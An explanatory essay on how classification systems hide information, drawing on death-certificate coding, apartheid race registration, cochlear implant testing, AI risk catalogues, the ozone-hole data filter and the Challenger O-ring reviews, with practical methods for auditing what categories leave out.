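Some deaths fit none of the specific codes in the disease list. Its designers placed "not elsewhere classified" boxes throughout the list, rather than one large residual category alongside the main groups of diseases. An unusual heart condition goes into a residual box among the heart diseases, so health officials at least know that it affected the heart. Bowker and Star consider this a simple but important way to handle uncertainty that nobody can remove, because it keeps the effects local and they don't fall mostly on one disease or place.

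But scattering also makes the total uncertainty harder to see. Suppose a country records 100,000 deaths a year in 20 groups, and each group has 150 deaths in its residual box. A minister might well ask about a single line of 3,000 deaths, which is 3 per cent of the total, but few would ask about twenty separate lines of 150.

A new disease could be hidden in the same way, particularly one that attacks different organs in different people. Its first victims might be spread over several residual boxes, with too few in each to attract attention. Doctors named AIDS only in the 1980s, and researchers have since been able to pick out some likely cases among earlier deaths. They need the original case notes to do this, because they could not tell from the codes alone which deaths belonged together.

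### People who fit no box

Bowker and Star also studied what happens to living people who don't fit a classification. Their most extreme example is apartheid, the system of racial segregation that South Africa's National Party built after it came to power in 1948. The Population Registration Act of 1950 required every citizen to have an official race. Based on that race, other laws restricted where people could live, work and go to school, and whom they could marry.

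The Act's three main groups were white, native and Coloured. Coloured was a residual category, legally defined as anyone who was neither white nor native. In 1959 the government split it into seven smaller groups, two of which, "Other Coloured" and "Other Asiatic", were also residual.

Most South Africans were first classified by race in the 1951 census. Deborah Posel's *What's in a name?* describes how the government gave much of the work to unemployed white party supporters with little education. The law required them to go by a person's appearance and what the community generally accepted, but didn't specify what to look for. Some officials pushed a pencil into a person's hair to see whether it stayed, and some felt ear lobes, which they believed were softer in black Africans. According to one newspaper, officials in Johannesburg classified a man who played soccer as a native and one who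 played rugby as Coloured.

Anyone who objected had thirty days to appeal. The average wait for a decision was fourteen months, according to Bowker and Star, and everyday activities during that time could harm a person's case. A child who hoped to become officially white couldn't go to a white school, but attending a Coloured school could later count as proof that the child was Coloured. Some families used correspondence courses instead, and one girl in Cape Town studied by post for eight years.

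### How many people objected?

The number of people who challenged their classification is uncertain. Bowker and Star write in their introduction that over 100,000 people made formal appeals, and later that about 100,000 applied for reclassification. In both places they write that most failed. But Posel found that appeals to the official boards were "remarkably few and far between". Both accounts could be right if most of the 100,000 never reached a board, but neither establishes this.

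The most precise early figures don't show how many people got the result they wanted. By May 1956 officials had dealt with 18,469 disputed cases, classifying 1,182 people as white, 9,642 as Coloured and 7,645 as Bantu, the government's later word for natives. In each case somebody had objected to the race a person claimed, so some of the objections may have come from officials or neighbours.

In 1968, 227 people were reclassified into a group with more rights, either from Bantu to Coloured or from Coloured to white, and all of them had asked to be. Another 38 were reclassified in the opposite direction, and only four of them had asked.

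People who could afford to go to court did better. Yvonne Erasmus, in *Negotiating racial boundaries*, studied 38 published Supreme Court appeals from 1956 to 1974 about which racial group someone belonged to. Individuals brought 33 of them and won 24 of those. The judges often relied on mistakes in procedure, such as a board's unfair questioning of a 70-year-old witness with a poor memory. These cases can't show how the ordinary applicant fared, because court was expensive and the law reports print mainly rulings that set a precedent. But they do show that the boards' decisions often failed under careful review, which most people never got.

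### Torque

Bowker and Star use *torque* for the twisting of a person's life when a formal classification doesn't match the course of that life, the groups the person belongs to, or where they are. They first apply it to tuberculosis patients, who could spend years in a sanatorium without a release date. Patients felt the strain when their expectations about career and family, the course of the disease, and the timetable of the doctors' tests conflicted for a long time.

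In South Africa, the strain could come from a mismatch between a person's official race and the rest of their life. When Sandra Laing was ten, officials expelled her from her white boarding school because she had brown skin, although her parents were white. She was now legally Coloured, and could keep living with her family only if they registered her as a servant. Her parents appealed, and after two years she was legally white again, but white parents still didn't want her in their children's classes. As an adult she lived with a black man and applied for another change of race so that this would be legal.

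Strain could also arise when two laws classified the same person differently. The housing rules followed the father's race, so a child with an Indian father and an African mother could grow up in an Indian area. But the population register generally gave such children the race of the parent with fewer rights, so at sixteen the child would receive an identity card as an African and might have to leave home.

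Interviews with residents of Sydenham, an area the government had set aside for Coloured people, give Bowker and Star's book some outside support. *The Population Registration Act and Popular Understandings of Race* reports that many of the residents had seen their own families break up. The interviews covered one neighbourhood and relied on memories of events from long before, but the residents were describing their own experiences, whereas Bowker and Star depended mainly on newspapers and other people's books.

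Before 1950, South African laws used different definitions of race, so the same person could count as Coloured at work and as native when they married. The Population Registration Act of that year assigned each person one race for all purposes. This was closer to the ideal of a consistent classification, but some people had relied on the inconsistencies to get by, and they now had fewer ways to live between the groups. A mistake in a category does more damage when more of a person's life depends on it. Even if the people who design a system can't prevent mistakes, they can control how much depends on each category.

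### Did the officials know?

Apartheid is a less convincing example of categories that blind the people who use them. Bowker and Star describe a government that tried to sort people by sharp, exclusive definitions and kept meeting people who didn't fit, but Posel argues that the definitions were deliberately vague. The system's designers thought establishing each person's race precisely would be "an uneconomical waste of time and money", and they preferred to rely on what white people regarded as common sense. A loose definition let officials treat almost anything about a person as evidence, from their furniture to their friends. Posel also writes in *Race as Common Sense* (2014) that the policy's architects explicitly recognised that their racial categories were constructs.

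The two accounts are more alike than they seem, because Bowker and Star also point out that mixing strict rules with loose judgements let officials use whichever suited them. But the accounts disagree about what the government intended, and this affects the remedy. Parliament debated the people who fell between groups at length, and newspapers printed their stories. Officials could see the suffering and still continued the policy. If they had overlooked these people, better information might have changed it.

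Paperwork gradually hid some features of people's lives from officials. *The Book of Life* (2014), the historian Keith Breckenridge's study of the population register, finds that officials in the early 1950s judged a person's race by whether a community accepted them, but by the late 1960s were working it out from the parents' records. Someone's friends, work and way of life could then count for little against a census-taker's old entry about their mother.

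The files also contained false reasons, much as death certificates do. The sociologist Graham Watson studied a school near Cape Town, which Watson calls Colander High. A committee there decided whether borderline children were white enough to attend. It rejected twenty, seven because a parent failed to appear and the rest mainly because of how the children looked. The principal normally told parents that the school was full and gave the local school board the same reason. Anyone who later relied on the board's correspondence would have concluded that the area needed more classrooms.

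Colander High was one of several "buffer schools" that took in these children. Spreading them across schools kept any one school from losing its status as white. It also meant that an outsider couldn't look in one place and see how many people the system didn't fit. Bowker and Star compare this with the residual categories scattered through the disease list.

### Is it more than a truism?

Bowker and Star write that every category "valorizes some point of view and silences another". They call this inescapable, and describe the choice of a category as "not bad, but dangerous".

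The claim that a shared classification hides things is partly true by definition, because treating cases as alike means ignoring some of their differences. No evidence could count against that part of the claim, so it is of little use for working out whether a particular form has misled its readers.

The claim that the omissions favour somebody's point of view is more substantial, but the book's evidence for it is mixed. In one health insurance company, doctors wanted very detailed codes so that they could charge for each procedure separately. Hospital administrators and the staff who entered the data wanted fewer, broader codes because these were quicker to use. Outsiders saw only the forms and the codebook, so they could not tell there had been an argument. This example fits the claim well. The limit of 200 diseases fits it less well, because it came from the size of a sheet of paper rather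 than from anyone's point of view, although somebody still had to choose which diseases to leave out.

Bowker and Star also chose cases in which classification had caused trouble, so the book can't show how often this happens. A post office that sorts letters by postcode ignores the handwriting, the stamp and the message, and it is hard to think of anyone this harms. A critic who looked long enough might find somebody, but if critics can always find a harmed group once they know the outcome, the theory hasn't predicted anything.

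The claim is most useful as a warning that adding a category for a neglected group may not solve the problem, because the new category can hide facts about other groups. In the 1990s some Americans of mixed race campaigned for a "multiracial" box on the census, because the existing categories made them choose between parts of their ancestry. Many civil rights groups opposed it, because they needed figures on black Americans to show discrimination and feared that the new box would lower those figures. In 1997 the government let people tick more than one race but did not add the box. As Bowker and Star would expect, each option would have made some facts easier to see and others harder.

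Bowker and Star also make the bolder claim that, over time, people change the world until it matches the categories. They call this *convergence*. If doctors record only the physical signs of an illness and offer only physical treatments, the records will contain only evidence that the illness is physical. They present this example as reasoning, without data, but Posel found something similar in South Africa. Employers had long given certain jobs to certain races, and officials then used people's jobs to decide what race they were. One appeal board counted a man's waiter uniform as evidence that he was Coloured.

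The prediction of convergence could be wrong. If convergence were strong, the number of people who didn't fit the categories should shrink over time, but that doesn't seem to have happened in South Africa. In 1984, more than thirty years after the Act, 795 people officially changed race, compared with 265 in 1968. However, these figures count only successful changes, so the rise may just reflect officials becoming more willing to approve them.

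Bowker and Star accept that convergence can break down, and that there is "no simple prediction" from who has influence over a classification to how people will use it. This makes their account hard to refute in general, but it can still be wrong about a particular system. In the district where doctors wrote "heart failure" on syphilis certificates, an investigator could recount the deaths from the patients' notes. If the recount left the decision about the clinic unchanged, the codes would have lost information without doing harm. The account would also be wrong about the district if the official who made the decision already knew about the hidden cases, perhaps because a local doctor had telephoned.

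## Finding what a set of categories leaves out

In the syphilis example, the investigator already suspected what the codes were hiding and could go straight to the patients' notes. People who work with a set of categories usually have no such lead. They can still search by listing the categories, then reading the cases in the residual category, sorting some cases afresh, comparing the result with someone else's records, and checking what the automatic filters reject. Each step misses some of what the categories hide.

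### List the categories and where they take effect

A category takes effect wherever it changes what happens to a case, such as in a box on a form, a code in a menu, a threshold in a program or a test that a product has to pass. The official codebook lists only some of these categories. The sociologist Howard Becker learned from a relative at an airline that clerks called a very angry customer "an irate" when they passed the call to a supervisor. The next time Becker had trouble with a ticket, he calmly told the clerk that he was an irate. The clerk was astonished that he knew the word, and the rest of the call went quickly.

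Bowker and Star, who tell this story, call the search for such hidden arrangements *infrastructural inversion*. Infrastructure is whatever people rely on without noticing it, such as wiring, standards and filing systems. Inverting it means examining it and asking how much it explains. Concerts, for instance, usually last about three hours, and the arrangements for parking attendants, ticket takers and hall rentals depend on that length. An eight-hour piece would upset these arrangements, so hardly anyone stages one. A listener who didn't know about them might conclude that composers have no interest in long works.

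Bowker and Star give four themes to guide the search. The first is *ubiquity*, meaning that classifications and standards are everywhere and depend on one another. Even a handwritten letter involves standards for the paper, envelope, glue, stamp and ink. The easiest way to find these classifications and standards is to follow a single case from beginning to end and write down every point where a person or program sorts it.

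Their theme of *materiality and texture* is that categories exist in physical things as well as in people's heads, so it helps to look at the form itself or use the actual screen. The codebook won't show, for example, that clerks can't save a record without choosing a cause, like the doctors who have to enter a diagnosis.

The *indeterminacy of the past* means that people keep redescribing old events in newer terms. Some historians use only the categories that people had at the time and others apply the best modern ones, but Bowker and Star want both. Someone reading an old fault log needs to know which codes technicians could choose from that year and what an engineer would call the same faults today. The reader also needs to know when each code was introduced, or they can mistake a new code for a new problem.

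The last theme, *practical politics*, concerns who decided what the system would make visible. Bowker and Star observe that the people with the most power and discretion get the loosest classification of their work. A cleaner's timesheet may have twenty lines and a director's only one, so anyone who used timesheets to look for wasted time would find most of it among the cleaners.

A list made this way can still be wrong about practice. In early nineteenth-century England the law prescribed death for a huge number of crimes, but juries seldom went along with it, and executions fell even as the law grew harsher. Somebody who listed only the statutes would have badly misjudged what happened to thieves. Interviews with the people who run a system help, but Bowker and Star warn that researchers who simply follow the insiders come to miss what the insiders miss. For example, someone who followed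 only the doctors who design the disease list in Geneva would never learn how other cultures classify illness. The list therefore also needs input from people on the receiving end, such as the patients, the customers or the workshop that gets the returned parts.

### Tests are categories too

An acceptance test belongs on the list because it sorts things into those that work and those that don't. People can easily leave it off because they think of a test as a measurement, not a choice. The history of the cochlear implant, a device that lets deaf people hear by electrically stimulating the auditory nerve, shows how much can depend on which test is chosen.

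Early cochlear implants had a single channel, which sent one signal to the inner ear. Multichannel implants send low-pitched and high-pitched sounds to different places, roughly as a healthy ear does. *A Socio-Cognitive Model of Technology Evolution* (Garud and Rappa, 1994) traces how researchers' beliefs about what was feasible, the devices they built and the routines they used to evaluate them shaped one another. The single-channel researchers, led by William House in Los Angeles, expected modest benefits, and they tested whether patients noticed everyday sounds and could lip-read better. The multichannel researchers hoped that patients would understand speech by ear alone, and tested for that. Each group's tests strengthened the beliefs that had led to them, and the other group's results seemed irrelevant.

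The choice of test mattered because the same patient could pass one and fail another. Baskent (2016) reports that some users of the early devices could recognise speech in an "open-set" test, where the listener hears a word without a list of possible answers. Most got useful help only in "closed-set" tests, which offer a few answers to choose from, or when they could also see the speaker's face. Suppose a patient picks the right word out of four 70 per cent of the time but can repeat only 5 per cent of words without a list. A clinic using the closed-set test would record a success, since guessing would give 25 per cent, but a clinic using the open-set test would record a failure.

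Both groups' approaches were reasonable. Noticing a car horn is a real gain for somebody who has heard nothing for years, and House's group also thought that a simpler device was safer. But a researcher who had only one group's results couldn't tell how that group's device would do on the other group's tests. Garud and Ahlstrom report in *Technology assessment* that researchers were already pleading for comparative testing in 1973. A large randomised trial run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs finally reported in 1993 that patients with multichannel devices understood speech better.

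A shared test is still a category and can leave things out. The trial emphasized speech, so it gave less weight to an implant's other benefits to its user. For each test on the list, it helps to write down one thing that users care about but the test does not measure, and to ask who would have chosen a different test.

### Read the residual box

The next step is to read the records filed under "other", not just count them. A few similar cases among them may point to a missing category. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) advise users of *RiskNet*, a large collection of news reports about harm involving AI, to treat "Other" in this way. They write that incidents in such broad categories may reflect new or poorly captured patterns as well as labelling mistakes.

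Often, though, cases that nobody could classify are recorded under an ordinary-looking name instead of in the residual category. Researchers who study causes of death call such entries *garbage codes*: causes that are on the official list but are useless for deciding how to prevent deaths. "Heart failure" is one, because it is the last stage of many diseases. To prevent these deaths, a health department needs to know whether the patient had blocked arteries, a damaged valve or years of high blood pressure.

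In 2020 Lene Mikkelsen and colleagues published a comparison of death records from 2015 or 2016 in six rich countries: Australia, Canada, Denmark, Germany, Japan and Switzerland. On average, 18 per cent of deaths had a code that they considered unusable (14 per cent in Australia and Canada, 25 per cent in Japan), and another 8 per cent had a code that was too vague. The most common garbage codes were unspecified causes, heart failure and senility. Only the first looks like a residual category, so an official who checked only the deaths marked "unspecified" would have greatly overestimated the quality of the records.

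Japan's health ministry has since recorded a steep rise in deaths from senility, which accounted for about 12 per cent of all deaths in 2023 and was the third most common cause. Whether senility is a garbage code depends on what the figures are for. The ministry tells doctors to use the term only when an old person dies naturally and there is no other cause to record. Relatives may find that a good enough account of a death at 97, and doctors may be right not to put a very old patient through tests to find a more precise one. But the code doesn't help someone planning a stroke service.

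### Why a small box proves little

A small residual box doesn't show that a set of categories fits, though managers sometimes assume it does. In a made-up example, a company records 400 equipment faults in a year, and its technicians file all but 20 under a specific code. Overheating caused 60 of the faults, but the log has no code for it. The technicians chose "hardware" when heat destroyed a circuit board, "software" when it made a program crash, and "user error" when somebody had stacked papers on the air vent.

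| Code | Faults | Caused by overheating | Share caused by overheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 160 | 24 | 15% |
| Software | 140 | 21 | 15% |
| User error | 80 | 12 | 15% |
| Other | 20 | 3 | 15% |
| Total | 400 | 60 | 15% |

The residual box holds only 5 per cent of the faults, and a manager who read every record in it would find three cases of overheating. The other 57 overheating cases have specific codes. An alert reader might notice that the three were alike and look for more, but forgetting them would be just as natural, since three faults out of 400 is less than 1 per cent.

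Comparing the codes with one another doesn't help either, because overheating accounts for the same share of each. Suppose also that all 60 of these faults happened in the summer quarter and that the other 340 were spread evenly over the year, at 85 a quarter. The summer would have 145 faults, 71 per cent more than any other quarter, yet each code's share would stay the same all year: 40 per cent hardware, 35 per cent software, 20 per cent user error and 5 per cent other. Pie charts of the four quarters would be identical, but a manager who saw the totals would probably ask what happened in the summer.

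This is the worst case. In a real log, technicians would probably file overheating under "hardware", making that code look a little too common. An easy check is to compare the totals by date, building, supplier or anything else technicians recorded without having to choose a code.

### Sort a sample again without the categories

A more thorough check is to take a random sample from the whole log, hide the codes, and ask someone to describe each case in their own words and then group the descriptions. A sample of 50 records from the fault log would contain seven or eight cases of overheating on average, and would have about a 99 per cent chance of containing at least three. The person should preferably not know the codebook, since someone who has used "hardware" and "software" for years will tend to recreate those categories.

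The method depends on how much the original record contains besides the code. If the technician wrote "board replaced, very hot to touch", a second reader can learn that the board was hot. If the technician wrote only "board replaced", sorting the records won't reveal the heat, and somebody has to interview the technician or watch the next few repairs.

One study shows what such a check can do and how easily people can read too much into it. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) used a language model to classify what 1,362 companies listed in Britain had written about AI in 9,821 annual reports. Its ten categories of AI risk included cybersecurity, regulation and effects on the workforce. To test whether the ten left anything out, Jaworski and Sutton had a model label 100 passages about AI risk freely, without seeing the categories.

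The model managed to label 96 of the passages and produced 107 different labels, many of them near-duplicates. A person then merged these by hand into eight themes. Six themes each directly matched one of the ten fixed categories. The other two, data governance and model ethics, were close to the categories for regulation and for reputation and ethics. No theme suggested a missing category. Four of the fixed categories never came up as themes: operational and technical failures, information integrity (which covers deepfakes and misinformation), environmental impact, and national security.

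This is fair evidence that the ten categories have no large gap, at least for the kind of passage in the sample. If a kind of risk appeared in 3 per cent of all such passages, a random sample of 96 would include no example of it about one time in twenty. If it appeared in 1 per cent, that would happen more than a third of the time. The real uncertainty is greater, because the passages came from only 15 companies, all of them large, and passages from the same company tend to be similar.

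Chance alone doesn't explain why four categories went unused. Few companies mention national security or the environmental harm from AI, so it isn't surprising that those two didn't come up. But operational and technical failure was one of the most common risks under the fixed categories. In 2025 it appeared in 24.2 per cent of all reports, more than half of those that mentioned any AI risk, and the proportion was similar in 2023 and 2024, the years the sample came from. It is odd that this theme disappeared when a model labelled passages freely.

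One possible reason is that the fixed categories include passages that barely fit them. The instructions for the main classification were to assign a category even on weak evidence. The model and a human annotator also agreed poorly about the ten categories. Their average overlap was 0.33, where 1 is a perfect match, although Jaworski and Sutton think the model was often right to add labels the annotator had left out. Another possible reason is how the labels were merged, since a label about unreliable models could end up under "model ethics" or "data governance" depending on who merged it. Anyone who repeats the exercise could have two people merge the labels separately, one of whom has never seen the fixed categories.

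The sample also had a limit that relabelling could not remove. Every passage in it had passed a filter for words such as "machine learning" and had been labelled "risk". The check could therefore show whether the ten categories divided the recognised risks sensibly, but it could not find a risk that a company had described without the filter's words, or one that nobody had recognised as a risk.

### Compare with a source that somebody else built

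Jaworski and Sutton's classification also had a label for harm that AI had already caused. Only nine passages, from seven of the 9,821 reports, received it, and when the researchers read them, only five described a real incident. The researchers don't conclude that AI rarely causes harm. Companies have little reason to describe such incidents to shareholders, and re-sorting the reports would not reveal incidents that the companies left out. The AI Incident Database, which volunteers compile mainly from news stories, listed 869 incidents by January 2025.

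*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) made this sort of comparison systematically. It used nearly 460,000 *model cards*, the pages on which developers describe the AI models they share on the website Hugging Face. It extracted every risk the developers mentioned and compared these with the AI Incident Database and with a collection of 967 risks from academic and industry frameworks, which represents what researchers worry about. It sorted all three sources into the same seven categories, and the table gives the share of each source that fell into five of them.

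| Category | Developers | Researchers | Reported incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human control | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

The other two categories (bias and toxic content, and system failures) made up about 81 per cent of what developers mentioned and 51 per cent of reported incidents. Developers apparently think mostly about what their model might get wrong and much less about how a dishonest person might use it. Most of the malicious use among the incidents was fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, such as a deepfake video used to cheat Canadian immigrants out of thousands of dollars. One model card in the catalogue did mention that a video model "outputs realistic faces", but Rao and colleagues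 point out that this is too vague to help anyone prevent such a fraud.

The gap between 4 and 22 per cent is a good reason to look further, but it doesn't measure how much developers overlook. The percentages shouldn't be expected to match, because one comes from developers' lists of possible problems and the other from a count of things that happened. A developer who adds ten notes about failures on long texts lowers the share of malicious use without thinking any less about fraud. Copying also distorts the figures. Of the model cards with a section on risk, 96 per cent had a section identical to another card's. Rao and colleagues included the copies in this comparison, so a paragraph pasted into thousands of cards counts thousands of times.

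The incidents are also an incomplete record of harm, so they can't be the standard for judging the other two sources. News stories favour sudden harm with a victim whom a reporter can name. Researchers gave 18 per cent of their attention to social, economic and environmental harm, which made up 4 per cent of the incidents. Rao and colleagues don't consider this attention exaggerated, because such harm builds up slowly and seldom makes a headline.

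Zhang and colleagues sorted the 54,386 incidents in another collection, RiskNet, into almost the same categories. Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm made up 18 per cent of them. In the AI Incident Database, nearly all the malicious use is fraud and disinformation, and almost none is cyberattacks or weapons. Changes in the world don't explain a difference that large. About two thirds of the reports that went into RiskNet came from a commercial collection of negative news in Chinese, and a model assigned the detailed categories, often disagreeing with human experts. Which harms appear to be neglected therefore depends partly on which news sources a collection uses.

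The categories used for the comparison can mislead as well. Rao and colleagues first sorted the developers' risks with an older scheme from the AI company DeepMind that had no category for ordinary system failures. The model that did the sorting put these failures under "representation and toxicity" rather than in a residual category, and "representation and toxicity" grew to more than 62 per cent of the risks. When the scheme included a category for system failures, 37 per cent of the risks went there and bias and toxicity fell to 44 per cent. A reader who saw only the older result would have thought developers were much more concerned with offensive content than they were. An unusually full category is therefore worth reading through, just as the residual category is. If two sources are sorted with the same scheme, anything the scheme has no category for will disappear from both.

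The most useful way to follow up such a gap is to look at individual cases. Somebody could take twenty of the reported frauds, find out which model each one used, and check whether its developer had a place to record that risk and what they wrote there. Of the 64,116 model cards with a section on risk, 52,983 still had only the default text there, which asks for the details. Most developers apparently had a place to describe risks but didn't use it, so they would probably have left a field for fraud empty too.

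### Check what the filters reject

Some sorting happens before anyone sees the case. A program may remove readings it categorizes as probable errors, and the people who use the remaining data may not know that the category exists.

The hole in the ozone layer is the standard cautionary tale. In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that average October ozone above their station at Halley Bay had dropped from about 300 Dobson units, the usual measure of ozone, to about 200. NASA's Nimbus 7 satellite had been measuring ozone over all of Antarctica since late 1978, but NASA had not announced any such loss. The popular explanation is that its software had been discarding the low readings as errors.

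The satellite team gives a different account. Richard McPeters and Pawan Bhartia, who worked on the measurements at NASA, have written that the program flagged any reading below 180 units as suspect but did not delete it. The team had chosen that limit because ground stations had not been reporting values anywhere near that low. In mid-1984, while processing the data for October 1983, the team noticed a sudden increase in flagged readings over Antarctica. They compared these with readings from the ground station at the South Pole, which had reported about 300 units. That suggested a fault in the satellite instrument, but the South Pole figures were wrong. Bhartia still sent a summary of the low readings to a conference before the British paper came out, and presented them in August 1985.

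McPeters and Bhartia were defending their own team's reputation, and they wrote most of their account long after the event. The conference paper supports them, because it covered the low readings of October 1983 and 1984, and they could hardly have reported readings they had lost. The satellite maps that NASA published in 1986, which went back to 1979, are weaker evidence than they seem. They show that the raw measurements survived, but those measurements would also have survived if the program had dropped the low values at a later stage and somebody had rerun it. On balance, the readings were flagged rather than discarded, so the popular story is wrong on this point.

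The filter may still have contributed to the delay. A flag marks a reading as a possible instrument error, and a program that skips flagged readings in effect deletes them. The limit of 180 was also poorly suited to detecting a trend, since an average could fall from 300 to 200, as it did at Halley Bay, with few readings low enough to be flagged. The number of flags finally alerted the team. One very low reading is probably an error, but a sharp rise in such readings over one region in one month needs an explanation, even if the cause turns out to be a broken sensor. Anyone who runs a filter can count what it rejects, by date and place, with almost no effort.

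Keyword filters are harder to check, because nobody sees what they reject. Jaworski and Sutton's filter sometimes let in the wrong passages because it picked out "ML", which means machine learning in some reports and megalitres in those of water companies. Anyone who reads the results can spot such mistakes. But if a company wrote only about its "intelligent systems", the filter rejected the passage and nobody read it. Jaworski and Sutton acknowledge this but do not estimate how many passages they lost.

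Zhang and colleagues tested their keyword filter on 9,561 reports from two existing databases of AI incidents. It kept 9,138 of them, or about 96 per cent. This suggests that the filter works well for the kinds of incident that people already recognise, since the editors of those databases had decided that AI was involved. The test gives little evidence of how the filter would treat a story in which the journalist never realised that AI was involved.

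A later stage of the same system loses more. It keeps only reports that have a definite actor, a type of incident, an AI system, and a time or place. In a test on 2,000 reports, the system found 147 of the 193 that people judged to describe a specific event. Zhang and colleagues accepted this loss to avoid mixing up separate incidents. But the rule also removes harm that has no date or place, such as a gradual loss of skill among people who rely on a program, so the collection will make sudden harm look more typical than it is.

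The direct way to check a filter is to read a random sample of what it rejected. This works well when a large share of the rejected items matter, but badly when the filter rejects an enormous number and only a tiny fraction matter. The largest source for RiskNet contained 674 million news articles. The keywords kept 2.3 million, and a model judged that 390,000 of these were about AI risk. If one in 10,000 of the rejected articles were also about AI risk, the keywords would have missed about 67,000, enough to raise the total by 17 per cent. A researcher who read 1,000 rejected articles would probably find none of these, and would have to read about 30,000 to expect three.

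It is more practical to look where the losses are likely to be. For a numerical threshold, that means checking the readings just beyond the limit. For keywords, it means running a second search with different words, preferably chosen by someone who describes the problem differently, such as the customers who complain about it. In the fault log, searching the technicians' notes for "hot", "fan" and "smell" would probably find most of the overheating cases in an afternoon, but someone would first have to think of looking for heat.

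## Reconstructing how a warning was treated as routine: Challenger and Columbia

Nobody keeping the made-up fault log had thought of heat, but NASA engineers had considered temperature and written about it a year before the rubber seals in a booster rocket failed on a cold morning and destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. So an inquiry had to find out what people did with the warning they already had.

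*Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and *Columbia* broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003. Each accident killed all seven crew members. Both left an unusually full record because NASA required staff to review known problems before each launch and give them labels, which helped determine what had to happen next. Some problems still escaped review. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the *Challenger* documents for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) and repeatedly found the same sequence, in which a sign of danger appeared, engineers officially acknowledged it and reviewed the evidence, managers officially accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. To reconstruct such a history, an investigator notes at each step what people knew, which label they chose, and which question they could leave unexamined because of that label.

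### The two rings

Each of the shuttle's two boosters was a stack of steel segments. The joints that workers assembled at the launch site were called *field joints*. In each one, two rubber O-rings about 0.28 inches thick kept the burning gas inside the booster. Putty shielded the rings from the heat. At ignition, pressure was supposed to push the first ring into the gap and seal it, with the second as a backup. Hot gas was not supposed to touch either ring.

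The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), known as the Rogers Commission, traced the trouble back to 1977, when the joint opened slightly in a pressure test instead of closing as it should have. An engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wrote that leaving the design alone was "unacceptable". The manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, doubted that the opening mattered and scheduled no tests to find out.

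In 1980 NASA gave the joint the code 1R, meaning that its failure could destroy the shuttle but that it had a backup. NASA admitted in the same document that nobody knew whether the second ring would seal once the joint had opened. Marshall removed the R in December 1982. NASA then waived its rule requiring a backup, less than a week before the next launch. Several managers still believed that the second ring would work in all but the worst cases, and some documents kept the old code for years. The corrected code was right but its users didn't act on it, so correcting a code doesn't guarantee that people will change their minds.

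### How damage became the baseline

On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded a primary O-ring to a depth of 0.053 inches. Nobody gave the damage a tracking number, so no one had to explain it. Nobody raised it at the reviews for the next flight either.

The tenth flight, in February 1984, damaged two more rings, and this time Thiokol filed a report. The company calculated that jets of gas coming through holes in the putty could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber. In a laboratory, a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still held. Based on this margin of about 5 per cent, managers agreed to fly again and accept some erosion. In the original design, gas never reached the rings. Now a burned ring met expectations as long as the burn was shallow enough, and finding out why gas was reaching the rings at all became less urgent.

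In January 1985 a shuttle launched with its joints at 53°F (12°C), the coldest so far. Soot got past the first ring in two field joints, and heat reached a second ring for the first time. Thiokol told Marshall that cold had made this more likely, that the next flight could behave the same way, and that the condition was acceptable. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, had asked for a history of all such damage, and he took an 18-page analysis to the next level of review. The version that reached the top level was one page long and did not mention temperature. It listed the risk as acceptable because the exposure was brief and there was a backup, and it cited the 1984 decision.

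Because of that reference, the reviewers didn't have to ask whether this was the same kind of damage, and it wasn't. The limit of 0.090 inches applied to a ring that had already sealed, but in January gas had blown past rings before they sealed. NASA had officially stopped counting on the backup ring in 1982.

Worse damage followed in April 1985, in the joint between a booster and its nozzle. The first ring had never sealed and had eroded by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and the second ring had eroded too. Mulloy put a *launch constraint* on the problem, which required managers to resolve it or justify flying with it, although the name suggests that it would stop the next launch. He waived the constraint for six flights in a row. He told the commission that the procedure was to check whether the latest damage fell within past experience, but each shuttle that came home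 damaged added to that experience.

Marshall and Thiokol also explained the April damage by saying that the leak test before launch had used too little air pressure to reveal a ring that wasn't sealing. They raised the pressure, although they knew that the air blew holes in the putty and that gas came through the holes. Damage to the nozzle joints had risen from 12 per cent of flights at the lowest test pressure to 56 per cent at the next and 88 per cent at the highest.

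In December 1985 a Thiokol engineer proposed closing the problem before the redesign was finished. Asked why, he told the commission, "Because I was asked to do it." On 23 January 1986 somebody marked it closed in the tracking system. Mulloy called the entry a mistake, but because of it the constraint did not come up in the review for *Challenger*'s last flight, five days later.

Vaughan calls this process the *normalization of deviance*, in which people gradually come to treat a departure from what they expected as normal. The deviance is from the design and may not break any rules. Vaughan argued that most of the people involved were following NASA's procedures. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission, compared the reasoning to Russian roulette, because each safe return seemed to make the next flight safer.

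### What the damaged flights could not show

On the evening before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying with the joints below 53°F (12°C). The joint that failed was at about 31°F (−1°C) at launch. Marshall objected to the advice, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it although their engineers still opposed the launch. The Rogers Commission noted that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the telephone conference, and that the officials who made the final decision did not know about the original advice.

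That evening, managers compared the temperatures of the flights that had suffered damage. For the field joints these were 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F, which shows no obvious trend. When the Rogers Commission added the flights without damage, it found a trend.

| Joint temperature at launch | Flights with damage | Flights without | Share damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 0 | 100% |
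| 66°F or above | 3 | 17 | 15% |

Every flight without O-ring damage had launched in warm weather, so a list of only the damaged flights left out most of the evidence about temperature. The undamaged rings don't help show how deep the burns can get, but they are needed to work out what causes the burns.

The commission's count of warm flights includes one whose boosters sank before anyone could inspect them, so the figure for warm flights with damage should be 3 out of 19. The counts also cover only field joints. If nozzle joints are included, the commission's list of damage shows that 10 of the 19 warm flights had damage, which makes the contrast with cold flights much weaker. Thiokol had told NASA in August 1985 that it considered the field joint the greatest risk, so focusing on the joint that later failed need not be hindsight.

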